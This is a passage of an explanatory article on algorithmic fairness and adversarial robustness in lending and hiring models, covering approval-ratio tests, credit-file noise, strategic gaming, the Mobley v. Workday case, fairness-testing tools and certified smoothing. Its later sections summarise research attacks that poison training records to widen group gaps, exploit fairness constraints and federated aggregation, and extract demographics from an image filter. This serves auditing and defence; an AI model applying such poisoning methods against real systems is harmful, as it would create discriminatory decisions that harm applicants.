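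A ratio below 0.8 is not conclusive, so the lender next asks whether the inputs and the cutoff serve a legitimate purpose, such as predicting default. It then looks for an alternative that predicts about as well and narrows the gap. If dropping $z$ barely changed the bank's losses but raised the ratio from 0.75 to 0.82, the bank would find it hard to justify keeping $z$.

American lenders generally may not ask applicants for their race except on mortgages, so they often estimate it from surnames and addresses. Errors in these estimates can hide a gap in approval rates. Suppose the true rates are 60% and 45%, and a random 20% of the people in each estimated group belong to the other one. The measured rates are then 57% and 48%, and their ratio rises from 0.75 to 0.84, so the bank would pass the 0.8 test only because of the errors.

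### Noisier files instead of a shortcut

In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) studied why American credit scores predict default less precisely for groups that lenders have historically underserved. They attribute the difference mainly to the information in people's credit files, such as short or sparse histories, rather than to how well the model fits the data. They estimate that making scores equally precise would roughly halve the gaps in mortgage approvals and in how accurately lenders allocate credit to disadvantaged groups. Niewzwaag and colleagues cite a Federal Reserve figure that roughly 11% of American adults have no credit record or one too limited to produce a score, with Black and Hispanic communities disproportionately affected.

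Noise in credit files can lead to refusals even when both groups are equally creditworthy. Suppose true creditworthiness averages 0 in both groups, and the bank measures it from files with random error. The best prediction multiplies each measurement by a number below 1, which moves it towards the average, and the multiplier is smaller when the file is noisier. If it is 0.8 for full files and 0.4 for sparse ones, people whose true creditworthiness is 1 score 0.8 on average with full files and 0.4 with sparse ones. With a cutoff of 0.5, the bank approves the typical person in this example who has a full file and refuses the equally creditworthy one who has a sparse file.

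Sparse files can bias a score while making it harder to manipulate, even with no shortcut feature. Raising the measurement by 0.1 adds 0.08 to the score of someone with a full file but only 0.04 to the score of someone with a sparse one. If group B has more sparse files, its creditworthy members are wrongly refused more often and also gain less from each unit of manipulation. Better records would reduce the bias but make the score respond more strongly to whatever those records contain.

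### An audit with both tests

Suppose the bank reviews 1,000 applications from each group. For each refusal, the tester searches for the cheapest permitted change that would reverse it. The decision counts as flippable if that change costs less than 200 and doesn't improve the applicant's ability to repay.

| | Group A | Group B | Ratio, B to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 1,000 | 1,000 | |
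| Approved now | 600 | 450 | 0.75 |
| Refused now | 400 | 550 | |
| Refusals that a permitted change flips | 80 (20%) | 44 (8%) | |
| Approved if everyone used those changes | 680 | 494 | 0.73 |

Manipulation would increase the demographic parity difference from 15 to 18.6 percentage points and lower the ratio further below 0.8.

The two measures need not move together. If $a$ is a group's approvals and $m$ the number of flippable refusals, the new ratio is

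$$\frac{a_B + m_B}{a_A + m_A} = \frac{a_B}{a_A} \cdot \frac{1 + m_B/a_B}{1 + m_A/a_A}.$$

The ratio stays at 0.75 if 60 refusals in group B are flippable, because 60 is the same share of 450 as 80 is of 600. The percentage-point gap stays the same only if 80 are flippable. With 70, the ratio would improve to 0.76 while the gap grew to 16 points, so the bank should choose its measure before it sees the results.

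The difference between flip rates of 20% and 8% is about five times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The drop in the ratio from 0.75 to 0.73 is only about 1.6 times its standard error. With samples of this size, the bank can be confident that group A's refusals are easier to flip, but not that manipulation would lower the ratio.

The bank also can't tell how many of the 124 flipped refusals would become bad loans. Some of these applicants might repay, which would mean the original refusal was wrong and the manipulation corrected it. To find out, the bank could approve a small random sample of refused applicants and see who repays. Until then, it knows only that these attacks would lead to at most 124 bad loans.

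### Who can afford to game a model

The flip counts might differ because the model scores the groups differently, or because the same change is harder for one group's members to make. *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan, 2019) analyses what happens when a decision-maker knows that people will game the rule and that one group can do so more easily.

Suppose a score of 50 or more means someone will repay, and a loan is worth 10 to every applicant. Adding a point to the score costs 1 in group A and 2.5 in group B, perhaps because its members have less spare cash to move between accounts. People in group A will then raise their scores by as much as 10 points, and people in group B by as much as 4.

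| Bank's cutoff | Lowest true score that gets a loan, A | Lowest true score that gets a loan, B |
|---|---|---|
| 54 | 44 | 50 |
| 57 | 47 | 53 |
| 60 | 50 | 56 |

No single cutoff is right for both groups. With a cutoff of 57, the bank lends to people in group A who will default and refuses people in group B who would repay. Hu and colleagues prove that a decision-maker's best choice produces this pattern whenever one group's costs are higher. They also find that subsidising the disadvantaged group's costs can leave both groups worse off, because the decision-maker adjusts the cutoff in response.

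A stricter cutoff can burden even people who get a loan. An applicant with a true score of 54 has to add 3 points to reach 57, which costs 3 in group A and 7.5 in group B. In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Milli, Miller and colleagues (2019) call the cost that qualified people bear the "social burden". They prove that any gain an institution makes by using a stricter cutoff to guard against gaming increases this burden, and that the burden can fall disproportionately on disadvantaged groups.

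These results support a different version of the shared-cause view, in which the model relies on a feature that people can change, and some groups can change it more easily than others, even if the groups don't differ on the feature itself. If the bank dropped or verified the fields that applicants manipulate, both the manipulation and the resulting unfairness would disappear. Retraining the model to reduce group differences in the existing records wouldn't fix either problem, because the records don't show how hard it is for each group to change the feature.

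### Hiring and the Workday case

Employers face similar problems when software ranks job applications. The software company Workday sells a tool called Candidate Skills Match, which compares the skills in a job posting with those in a CV. The tool reports the match to the employer as strong, good, fair or low, according to *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings* (Strydom, 2026). An applicant who knows to copy phrases from the posting might improve the result in minutes.

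Gaming can do more direct harm to other applicants in a ranking than in lending. If a recruiter reads only the top 20 of 200 applications and 10 applicants get into the top 20 by copying, they push out 10 others. A bank can approve an extra loan without refusing another applicant.

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in February 2023. According to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), he alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday's AI tools and got none of them, and that some rejections came within hours. The plaintiffs argue that his CV could have indicated his race because it lists Morehouse College, a historically Black institution. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that they also argue employment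 gaps can serve as "proxy indicators" of disability or illness. Workday denies wrongdoing and says its technology considers only job qualifications.

Like the women's colleges in the Amazon example, both details could cause bias and be open to manipulation. For example, an applicant can hide a short employment gap by listing only the years they held each job. But nobody has yet shown that Workday's tools give either detail substantial weight, and the lawsuit concerns discrimination, not attacks on the software.

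The court has made several rulings but has not decided whether the tools discriminate:

- In July 2024, it allowed the applicants to sue Workday as an agent of the employers. As Strydom explains, the court contrasted Workday with the maker of a spreadsheet that an employer uses to filter out people over 40. The spreadsheet takes no part in choosing whom to hire, whereas Workday's tools allegedly do.
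- In May 2025, it let applicants aged 40 and over join a nationwide age claim. The US District Court for the Northern District of California (2025) called disparate impact on people over forty "the critical issue" in the claim.
- In June 2026, it allowed claims under California law and the federal disability law to proceed. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* records that in July it refused to let Workday appeal immediately on the age claims.

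In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked the court to certify a class action. On 10 November, Workday opposed the request and asked the court to break up the group bringing age-discrimination claims, which more than 15,000 people had joined. The hearing is on 9 March 2027.

According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that two companies built the three disputed features and trained them on different data, and that each employer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them. Workday also says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the people who joined the age claim. If Workday is right, the assessor can't calculate a single approval ratio for the company and would need one for each feature and employer.

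Workday makes a weaker argument when it says the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not. BIN 1230 cites a figure of 356 million applications and 27 million job offers through Workday's recruiting software in 2024, or about one offer for every 13 applications, so most applicants would report rejections with or without the AI features. A better test would measure how the gap between groups changed at the same employer after it switched a feature on.

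Mobley's rejections prove little on their own for a similar reason. An applicant with an independent 2% chance of an offer each time would still have a 13% chance of getting no offers from 100 applications. The case therefore depends on data about many applicants, which the plaintiffs have struggled to get. The court refused in May 2026 to order Workday to hand over its customers' applicant data, and it treated Workday's bias tests of Candidate Skills Match as legally privileged. Workday also says the plaintiffs' expert didn't analyse age because the data contained no ages.

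Federal agencies may be less help than before. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces American employment discrimination law, supported Mobley earlier in the case. But Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) reports that the guidance the agency cited on the adverse impact of AI later disappeared.

### What carries over from testing faces

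As with the face check, the bank should measure unfairness and manipulation at the cutoff it uses, report results for combined groups such as older women, and repeat both tests after any change to the model or the cutoff. For a hiring tool without a fixed cutoff, the tester should look at whose applications recruiters read.

Other parts of the face test don't transfer to credit and hiring models. Someone testing face recognition knows whether two photographs show the same person, but a lender rarely learns whether someone it refused would have repaid, and an employer rarely learns how a rejected applicant would have performed. NIST can also run many suppliers' face algorithms on the same photographs. A CV tool's results, however, depend on the job posting, the employer's settings and the other applicants, so a good result at one employer is weak evidence of how the tool will perform at the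 next.

The two failures can also affect different groups. In the face check they affected the same group, because closely spaced embeddings made its members easier both to confuse with each other and to impersonate. In the loan audit, group B has more refusals but fewer that can be flipped, so a bank that searched for attacks only in group B would miss most of them.

A test that alters selfies should allow equally large changes for every group, but doing the same for loans would be misleading. Moving 500 into a savings account for a month costs nothing for someone who has the money elsewhere, while someone else may have to borrow it at high interest. The tester should set limits in money and time, estimate how much of each the changes take for each group, and report the flip counts at several limits. If group A's advantage appears only when applicants can spend more than 150, the cost of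 the changes probably explains it. If the advantage remains when the changes are free, the tester should examine the model's weights and how close each group's refused applicants are to the cutoff.

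## Searching for bias and for attacks with one procedure

An attacker looks for a small change to an input that produces a different decision. A tester can look for bias in much the same way, by changing something about an applicant that shouldn't matter and checking whether the decision changes. The two searches are so similar mathematically that researchers have reused attack methods to find unfair decisions.

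### Two requirements in one form

Individual fairness, the requirement that similar people receive similar decisions, comes from Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*. Write $h(x)$ for the probability that the bank approves applicant $x$, and $d(x,x')$ for how much two applicants differ in ways that matter for the loan. The requirement is then

$$|h(x) - h(x')| \le L \, d(x,x') \quad \text{for every pair } x, x'.$$

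The constant $L$ limits how fast outcomes may change with distance. If $L$ is 1 and two applicants are 0.1 apart, their chances of approval may differ by at most 10 percentage points.

Robustness requires the decision to stay the same for every $x'$ within a small distance $\varepsilon$ of $x$. A tester can check either requirement by computing

$$\max_{x' \in A(x)} |h(x') - h(x)|,$$

where $A(x)$ is the set of allowed changes to $x$. For robustness, $A(x)$ contains what an attacker could submit, and the maximum has to be zero. For fairness, $A(x)$ contains the people within a chosen distance of $x$, and the maximum may be at most $L$ times that distance.

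*fAux* (2022), which proposes a fairness test, describes the two criteria as "nearly identical" but notes that the tests have different aims. In practice, the tests differ mainly in which changes they allow.

| Change to the application | Can an attacker use it? | Can a fairness tester use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Age from 58 to 32 | No, the bank checks documents | Yes |
| Phone and email provider | Yes | Yes, if they have no bearing on repayment |
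| Income overstated without a payslip check | Yes | No, income matters for repayment |

An adversarial example has to make the model decide wrongly, so a robustness tester needs to know the right answer. A fairness tester only needs to find two similar people who get different decisions. This makes fairness testing suitable for lenders, who rarely know whether the applicants they refused would have repaid.

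A strict yes-or-no rule can't satisfy the fairness condition, however. If the bank approves everyone who scores above 0, two almost identical applicants who score 0.01 and −0.01 have approval chances of 100% and 0%. Dwork and colleagues therefore allow partly random decisions, with the chance of approval rising gradually with the score. Most of the tools below check the simpler condition that two people who differ only in protected attributes, such as race or gender, get the same decision.

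### From random pairs to gradients

*Fairness Testing* (Galhotra, Brun and Meliou, 2017) introduced Themis, a tool that generates applications, changes their protected attributes and measures causal discrimination, the share of applications for which the decision changes. Comparing approval rates alone can miss discrimination. In one of the paper's examples, a bank lends to a random 30% of one group and to the 30% of another group with the most savings. The demographic parity difference is zero, although the bank chooses borrowers differently in each group.

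The tests covered 20 models trained on census and credit data, 12 of them designed to avoid discrimination. One decision tree, designed to be fair on gender, gave men and women favourable predictions at rates only 0.52 percentage points apart. Yet changing gender alone altered 11.27% of its predictions. In another model, changing race alone altered 0.05% of predictions, but changing race and country together altered 98.1%.

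Small differences between these figures mean little. Galhotra and colleagues prove that causal discrimination can't be lower than the gap between group rates, but in some of their measurements it is lower, by up to 1.7 percentage points. This must be estimation error, and it is far too small to explain the difference between 0.52% and 11.27%.

Random sampling wastes effort when unfair pairs are rare, so some later tools searched near the pairs they had already found. According to *Enhanced Fairness Testing via Generating Effective Initial* (2022), AEQUITAS did this with random changes, while SG used a decision tree and symbolic reasoning.

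Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *White-box fairness testing through adversarial sampling*, borrowed gradients from attacks on neural networks. Their method, ADF, works as follows:

1. Choose starting records from different parts of the dataset, so that the search covers many kinds of people.
2. Copy a record and change only the protected attribute. If the two decisions differ, save the pair.
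3. If they agree, use the model's slopes to choose which other attributes to change and in which direction, so that the two predictions move apart. Make the same change in both copies and return to step 2.
4. Around each saved pair, change the attributes that affect the output least. The new pair will probably get different decisions too.

Step 3 uses the same slopes as an attack, but an attacker has to stay close to the original input, whereas both copies here can move far from the original person. ADF therefore often generates pairs of people who don't exist. It keeps each value within its permitted range, but it could still generate a 25-year-old with 30 years in the same job.

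ADF explored about 9 times as much of the input space as earlier methods and found about 25 times as many unfair pairs, while taking between a seventh and a half of the time. In an extended version, *Automatic Fairness Testing of Neural Classifiers through Adversarial Sampling* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2021), retraining on the pairs cut discrimination by 57.2% on tabular data and 60.2% on text. *Efficient White-Box Fairness Testing through Gradient Search* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhang) presents a successor, EIDIG, which found 19.11% more pairs than the previous best method, was more than twice as fast, and cut discrimination by 80.03% after retraining.

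The number of pairs depends on the tool as well as the model, so it doesn't measure how biased the model is. To compare two loan models, the bank should run the same tool on both for the same length of time. To estimate how many customers are affected, it should change the attributes of a random sample of real applicants.

Gradient methods also need access to the model's internals, which a supplier may refuse to give. *Approximation guided Fairness Testing through Discriminatory Space Analysis* (2024) presents a black-box alternative, AFT. It builds decision trees that approximate the model and generates test cases from paths through them. The trees play the same role as the substitute model in a transfer attack.

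### One applicant, two searches

The bank's loan model doesn't take group as an input, so a test that changes only the group label would never change a decision and would find no bias. In the score $r + 3z$, the groups differ through $z$, the number derived from phone and email provider, so the tester has to change this proxy instead. Assume the tester decides that $z$ has no bearing on repayment, so two applicants with the same $r$ count as similar whatever their $z$.

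The search starts with a typical group B applicant with $r$ = 0.9 and $z$ = −0.25. The score is 0.15, so the bank approves the loan. A copy with group A's typical $z$ of 0.25 scores 1.65 and is also approved. The slope on $r$ is 1, so lowering $r$ moves the lower score towards the cutoff. The tester subtracts 0.2 from $r$ for both, and the scores become −0.05 and 1.45. The bank now refuses the group B applicant and approves the group A copy. The tester then searches nearby values and finds that the decisions differ for every $r$ between −0.75 and 0.75.

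To search for attacks, the tester keeps the procedure and replaces the allowed changes. An applicant may now raise $z$ by up to 0.1.

| Applicant | Score | With the other group's typical $z$ | With $z$ raised by 0.1 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group B, $r = 0.9$ | 0.15 | 1.65 | 0.45 | Neither search finds anything |
| Group B, $r = 0.7$ | −0.05 | 1.45 | 0.25 | Both searches change the decision |
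| Group B, $r = 0.3$ | −0.45 | 1.05 | −0.15 | Only the fairness search does |
| Group A, $r = -0.8$ | −0.05 | −1.55 | 0.25 | Only the attack search does |

The weight on $z$ causes every changed decision in the table, but the two searches mostly flag different people, so a bank that tested for only one failure would miss part of the problem. In a model with hundreds of inputs, both searches could flag the same applicant for unrelated reasons, so overlap alone wouldn't show a common cause.

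### Searching during training

Yurochkin, Bower and Sun (2019), in *Training individually fair ML models with Sensitive Subspace Robustness*, treat individual fairness as a form of robustness and use the search to train models. Their method, SenSR, starts with a list of "sensitive directions" along which people may differ and still count as comparable. For a model predicting income from census data, the list contained gender, race and, to deal with proxies, the combination of other inputs that best predicted gender.

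For each training example with input $x$ and label $y$, the search looks for the comparable person on whom the model does worst:

$$\max_{x'} \; \ell(x', y) - \lambda \, d(x, x')^2.$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for moving away from $x$. Moving along a sensitive direction adds no penalty because it does not increase $d$. SenSR then trains the model on the examples this search finds, much as adversarial training uses attacked inputs.

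The table compares SenSR with ordinary training and two alternatives. The last two columns show how often a prediction stayed the same when the researchers changed only the attributes named.

| Training method | Balanced accuracy | Husband or wife | Gender and race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.9% | 84.8% | 86.5% |
| Sensitive directions removed from the data | 82.7% | 86.8% | 100% |
| Adversarial debiasing, aimed at group gaps | 81.5% | 80.7% | 84.1% |
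| SenSR | 78.9% | 93.4% | 98.4% |

Removing the sensitive directions made predictions fully consistent when gender or race changed, but hardly helped when "husband" became "wife". SenSR made predictions much more consistent under that change, even though nobody had specified it in advance, but lost 4 points of accuracy. Adversarial debiasing reduced the gaps between groups but treated individuals less consistently than ordinary training did.

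SenSR relies on the labels being correct, because it pushes predictions for comparable people towards the recorded answer. If the bank's records wrongly list group B's borrowers as defaulters, SenSR would train the model to refuse everyone comparable to them.

### A proof instead of a search

A search that finds nothing may have missed something. Yeom and Fredrikson (2020), in *Individual Fairness Revisited*, instead obtain a proof of individual fairness by adapting randomized smoothing, a defence against adversarial examples. The smoothed model adds random noise to many copies of an application and returns the share that the original model approves.

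Suppose the bank approves every score above 0, and smoothing adds noise $t$ to the score with density $w e^{-2w|t|}$. An applicant with a positive score $s$ then gets an approval share of

$$1 - \tfrac{1}{2} e^{-2ws}.$$

This share never changes by more than $w$ per unit of score. With $w = 1$, applicants who score 0.1 and −0.1 get shares of about 59% and 41%, instead of 100% and 0%. The 18-point difference is within the 20 points that the fairness condition allows.

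Yeom and Fredrikson prove that the same approach, smoothing, works for any original model and every pair of applicants. A robustness certificate from smoothing is weaker in that its guaranteed safe distance varies between inputs. On four real datasets, neural networks smoothed with Gaussian noise were often about as accurate as the originals.

But the guarantee applies to the approval share, which the bank still has to turn into a decision. If it approves everyone with a share above 50%, applicants just above and just below that line will again get opposite results. To keep the guarantee, the bank would have to approve people at random in proportion to their shares, which a refused applicant may find hard to accept.

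### How far each group is from the boundary

Unlike individual fairness, which compares people with one another, robustness bias compares groups by how small a change is enough to flip a decision. *Fairness Through Robustness* (Nanda, Dooley and colleagues, 2020) shows that a model can classify everyone correctly and still have this bias. In its example, an attacker with a fixed limit on changes can flip the decisions for 70% of one subgroup and 30% of another. A different decision boundary also classifies everyone correctly, but the attacker can then flip the decisions for only 30% of each subgroup.

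For a linear model, the distance to the boundary is the absolute value of the score divided by the length of the weight vector. With weights of 1 and 3, that length is $\sqrt{10}$, so an applicant who scores −0.05 is about 0.016 from the boundary. This distance assumes that the applicant can change both inputs, so for loans a better measure is the permitted change that takes the least effort.

Nobody can compute this distance exactly for a large neural network, so Nanda and colleagues estimate an upper and a lower bound. If an attack flips the decision with a change of 0.8, the boundary is at most 0.8 away. Smoothing gives the lower bound, a distance within which the decision almost certainly won't change, although strictly speaking this applies to the smoothed model rather than the original.

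They checked the estimates on simple models whose exact distances they could compute. Across 151 groups of images, the attacks correctly showed whether a group was more or less robust than the rest in 83% of cases, compared with 66.9% for smoothing. Guessing would be right about half the time, so I wouldn't rely on smoothing alone to decide which group is easier to attack.

When networks predicted people's age range on UTKFace, images of Black people were less robust and images of Asian people more robust across the networks tested. On Adience, another face collection, robustness hardly differed between men and women. The UTKFace pattern fits the earlier age-check tests, in which simple changes of appearance rarely flipped results for East Asian people, but not the impersonation tests by Rosenberg and colleagues, in which altered photographs of White people succeeded most often. Robustness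 bias seems to depend on the task as well as the group.

The summary score that Nanda and colleagues use also mixes robustness with accuracy. It gives misclassified people a distance of zero, so a group's score equals its accuracy multiplied by the average distance of its correctly classified members from the decision boundary. Suppose a model is right about 80% of group A and 60% of group B, and the people it gets right are on average 0.5 from the boundary in both groups. The scores are 0.40 and 0.30, so group B looks 25% less robust, even though an attacker needs equally large changes, on average, to flip a correct classification in either group.

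The UTKFace models were right only 66% to 71% of the time, so unequal accuracy may explain part of the result. This is a serious problem for anyone testing the shared-cause view, because the score would make errors and vulnerability look connected even if they weren't. The bank should report accuracy separately and measure distances only for people the model classified correctly. Nanda and colleagues also define a measure restricted to correctly classified people.

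### Certified scores by class

In *GF-Score*, Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026) measure unequal robustness without running attacks. For each image, they calculate how much more confident the model is in the correct class than in the runner-up. A larger margin guarantees that an attacker must change the image more. They then average the results for each class and compare the averages.

These classes are the model's possible answers, such as "cat" or "truck", not groups of people. "Cat" was the least robust class in 13 of 17 models trained on CIFAR-10. Two of five ImageNet models had at least one class with a certified robustness of zero, although their overall scores were positive.

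Shah and colleagues report that more robust models tend to have larger gaps between their best and worst classes, and see a tension between robustness and fairness. Their figures support this only for absolute gaps. Augustin2020 has an average score of 0.488, a gap of 0.435 and a weakest-class score of 0.218. The corresponding figures for Wu2020 are 0.105, 0.111 and 0.047, so the worst-off class is better protected in the more robust model despite the larger gap. They also calculate a Gini coefficient, which measures inequality relative to the average. The five CIFAR-10 models with the highest average scores have the five lowest coefficients.

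For the bank's loan model, the classes would be "will repay" and "will default". Scores by class would show whether correct approvals or correct refusals are easier to overturn, but not whether decisions are easier to overturn for one group of applicants than for another. Since each class score is a simple average of margins, the bank could average the same margins separately for groups A and B.

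### Who counts as similar

All the fairness searches depend on a decision about which people are similar, and no algorithm can make that decision. The simplest rule treats people as similar if all their non-sensitive attributes are identical. *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024) calls this rule too permissive, because attributes such as postcodes can be closely related to ethnicity. The bank's model passes under this rule, since two applicants with the same $r$ and $z$ always get the same score.

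A bank could also choose a definition to suit its model. Yeom and Fredrikson prove that every model is individually fair under some measure of distance, because one can define the distance between two people as the difference between their outcomes. They suggest finding the tightest simple measure under which a model is fair, then asking whether it is reasonable. For the score $r + 3z$, it is

$$d(x,x') = |r - r'| + 3\,|z - z'|.$$

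To defend its model, the bank would have to argue that a difference of 0.1 in the number derived from someone's phone and email provider matters as much as a difference of 0.3 in their repayment record. Dwork and colleagues want the measure to be public and open to debate. They expect that a regulator would typically impose it or a civil rights organisation would propose it.

A narrow list of cases to treat alike can also make a model look fairer than it is. Yurochkin and colleagues trained a model to judge whether words are positive or negative. With ordinary training, the gap in scores between names typical of White and Black Americans was 7.01. Their method, SenSR, which requires the model to treat personal names alike, reduced the gap to 0.30 when it learned which differences to ignore from a general list of baby names, and to 0.11 when it learned them from the exact names used in the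 test. But on a pair of sentences about Italian and Mexican food, the version trained with the test names had a gap of 1.11, compared with 0.23 for the other version.

Even a reasonable definition can permit very unequal results between groups. Suppose 900 applicants belong to group A and 100 to group B, and 90 people in each group have sparse credit files. If sparse and full files are far apart on the agreed measure, the bank can refuse everyone with a sparse file. The bank would then treat similar people alike but refuse 90% of group B and 10% of group A. If the other ten people in group B also had sparse files, the bank could refuse the whole group and still satisfy the condition. In a similar example from Dwork and colleagues, a hostile loan advertisement drives away nearly all of a minority without violating individual fairness.

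They also prove how large such a gap can be. When two groups are the same size, each person in one can be paired with a different person in the other so that the average distance within pairs is as small as possible. If $L = 1$ and no distance exceeds 1, that average is the largest difference in approval rates that the condition permits. An average of 0.05 limits the gap to 5 percentage points, while an average of 0.9 allows a gap of 90 points.

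A model that refuses every applicant passes both tests, because no change to an application alters its decision. The bank should therefore report its approval rates, the demographic parity difference and the equal opportunity difference alongside the results of any search.

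## Checking whether an attacker can use bias or create it

An attacker can make a loan model biased by tampering with its training data, or can exploit a bias that nobody planted. In both cases one failure leads to the other, which is different from the two sharing a cause, such as the heavy weight on $z$.

### How a gap can widen while accuracy stays the same

In the first example, the bank decides correctly on 163 of the 200 applicants, approving 89 who would repay and refusing 74 who would default. Suppose poisoned records shift the decision boundary so that the bank approves eight more people in group A and refuses eight more in group B. Applicants near the boundary are hard to predict, so assume that four of each eight would repay.

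| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 163 of 200 | 163 of 200 |
| Total approvals | 105 | 105 |
| Approval rate, group A | 60% | 68% |
| Approval rate, group B | 45% | 37% |
| Demographic parity difference | 15 points | 31 points |
| Equal opportunity difference | 20 points | 35 points |

In group A, the bank makes four more good loans and four more bad ones, which cancel out. In group B, it avoids four bad loans and loses four good ones. If it monitors only accuracy and the total number of loans, it will not notice these changes.

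Very large gaps are harder to hide. A model that approved everyone in group A and nobody in group B would be right about only 110 of the 200 applicants, so accuracy would fall from 81.5% to 55%.

### Experiments with poisoned records

Most early poisoning attacks were designed to make models less accurate. Solans, Biggio and Castillo (2020), in *Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness*, instead searched for training records that would widen the gap between a privileged and an unprivileged group. They used artificial datasets of 2,000 records and COMPAS, a dataset on 6,167 offenders in Florida that researchers use to predict rearrest.

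On the artificial data, the attack widened the gaps in every setting, with a moderate loss of accuracy. The effect was larger where the groups already differed more. Attackers who couldn't see the model or its training data also succeeded, by computing the poisoned records on a substitute model. But on COMPAS, their results became erratic once they added more than about 20% poisoned records, and accuracy sometimes fell enough to reveal the attack. Poisoned records computed on a logistic regression had less effect on decision trees and random forests.

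On the artificial data, the poisoned models gave many more favourable decisions to undeserving members of the privileged group, but wrongly refused deserving members of the unprivileged group slightly less often than before. A bank's auditor who tracked only wrongful refusals in the unprivileged group would have seen an improvement and could have been misled.

*Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks* (Mehrabi, Naveed and colleagues, 2020) tested two more kinds of poisoning on COMPAS, German credit records and a survey of drug use, grouping people by gender. The first, "anchoring", adds records that resemble those of people in the same group but have the opposite outcome. The second increases the covariance between group membership and distance from the decision boundary, which some fairness methods limit, and it widened the gaps between men and women the most.

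For comparison, they ran an attack aimed only at accuracy. It caused many errors but had little effect on fairness, and Solans and colleagues found much the same on COMPAS. A model that is easy to poison therefore doesn't become very biased under every attack. In these tests, the large gaps came mainly from attacks designed to create them.

*Adversarial Bias* (Chan and Tong, 2025) measured how much such attacks reduce accuracy when they add as many poisoned records as there are real ones. On COMPAS, one version of anchoring widened a logistic regression's demographic parity difference by 61 points and lowered its accuracy by 13 points. It narrowed a decision tree's gap by 6 points. The paper's own attack widened the gap for all 12 combinations of model and dataset, by 11 to 79 points, but it also lowered accuracy by 4 to 42 points. A bank should certainly notice that its number of loan records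 had doubled, and would probably notice a 42-point drop in accuracy.

### When the fairness rule becomes the target

Training a model to treat groups equally can make it easier to poison. Chang, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *On Adversarial Bias and the Robustness of Fair Machine Learning*, trained logistic regressions under a limit on the fairness gap

$$\Delta = \max_{y} \big| P(\hat Y \neq y \mid Y=y, G=\text{A}) - P(\hat Y \neq y \mid Y=y, G=\text{B}) \big|,$$

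where $\hat Y$ is the prediction and $Y$ the true outcome. In words, they compared the groups' error rates separately for each true outcome and took the larger difference.

The table shows average results on COMPAS, with race as the group. The attacker added 10% more records and could choose which ones, but could not change them.

| Largest gap allowed in training | Gap on clean test data, no attack | Gap on clean test data, after attack |
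|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.29 |
| 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.37 |
| 0 | 0.07 | 0.53 |

Without an attack, the constrained models were much fairer than the unconstrained one. Under attack they were less fair, and the strictest limit gave the worst result. They also lost more accuracy. With 20% more records, they did little better than a model that always predicts the most common outcome.

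The reason is that a fairness constraint gives small groups extra weight. Suppose the bank has 1,000 loan records, of which only 50 are defaults by people in group B. An attacker who adds 100 more such records controls 9% of the dataset but two thirds of that subgroup. The added records may have little effect on an ordinary model, but a model that has to equalise error rates among defaulters must fit them, which makes it less accurate elsewhere.

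The size of these effects may not carry over to a real bank. Chang and colleagues took the hardest cases out of the clean training and test data and let the attacker draw on them, which probably helped the attack. But the conflict also has theoretical support. *Optimal Fair Learning Robust to Adversarial Distribution Shift* proves that the best possible yes-or-no classifier loses a guarantee of stable accuracy under malicious noise once it has to satisfy a fairness constraint. Allowing partly random decisions restores the guarantee, though few lenders would want to approve loans that way.

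An attacker can also target fairness rules when several lenders train one model together. Each lender trains a copy on its own customers' data and sends a server only the changes to that copy. The server then averages the changes from all the lenders. A dishonest lender can send changes from a copy that is accurate but biased.

A rule called FairFed reduces the influence of lenders whose fairness scores are far from the average. Trivedi, Kaaniche and colleagues (2026), in *Fairis*, prove that an attacker can exploit this by matching the average, which may itself be unfair. Under their alternative, lender $k$ gets the share

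$$\omega_k = \frac{\eta - F_k}{\sum_j (\eta - F_j)},$$

where $F_k$ is the equal opportunity difference on the lender's own data and $\eta$ is a number slightly above 1. If three lenders have scores of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.6 and $\eta$ is 1.01, the third gets 18% of the influence instead of 33%.

The test of the rule used three participants, one of them malicious. On credit card data from Taiwan, a moderately biased attacker's model lost only about half a percentage point of accuracy, so an accuracy check would have missed it. The rule cut the attacker's influence from 33% to 20%. On the Adult Income dataset, the rule failed against all but the strongest attack because the honest participants' models were already so unfair that the attacker's looked fairer than average. The attacker's influence there was as high as 34%.

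The attacker gained little by gaming FairFed. On German credit data, its influence rose from 34.2% to 34.9%, but to match the average it had to give up about four fifths of the bias it could otherwise have introduced. On the other two datasets, it never managed to match the average.

More seriously, the new rule relies on each lender to report its own fairness score honestly, a weakness that Trivedi and colleagues acknowledge. A lender willing to send a biased model might also lie about its score. Even if every lender is honest, the scores can miss bias in their combined decisions. Suppose one lender has 99 creditworthy applicants from group A and 1 from group B, and approves them all. Another has 1 from group A and 99 from group B, and approves none. Each lender has an equal opportunity difference of zero, but together they approve 99% of creditworthy applicants in group A and 1% in group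 B.

### Making a model reveal what else it has learned

An impostor who exploits a group's higher false match rate is using a bias that already exists. Cerreta and Costa (2026), in *Everyone's a little bit racist*, describe a less obvious case. They made a deployed image filter reveal people's demographic group without changing its training data or weights. The filter's only job is to separate ordinary pictures from unsafe ones, such as those showing sex or violence.

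The attack depends on "overlearning", the tendency of a model to learn attributes that are not part of its task. A network that detects unsafe images has to learn many details of how people look, and some of these differ between groups. The differences can remain in its internal features and scores even if they never affect an ordinary decision.

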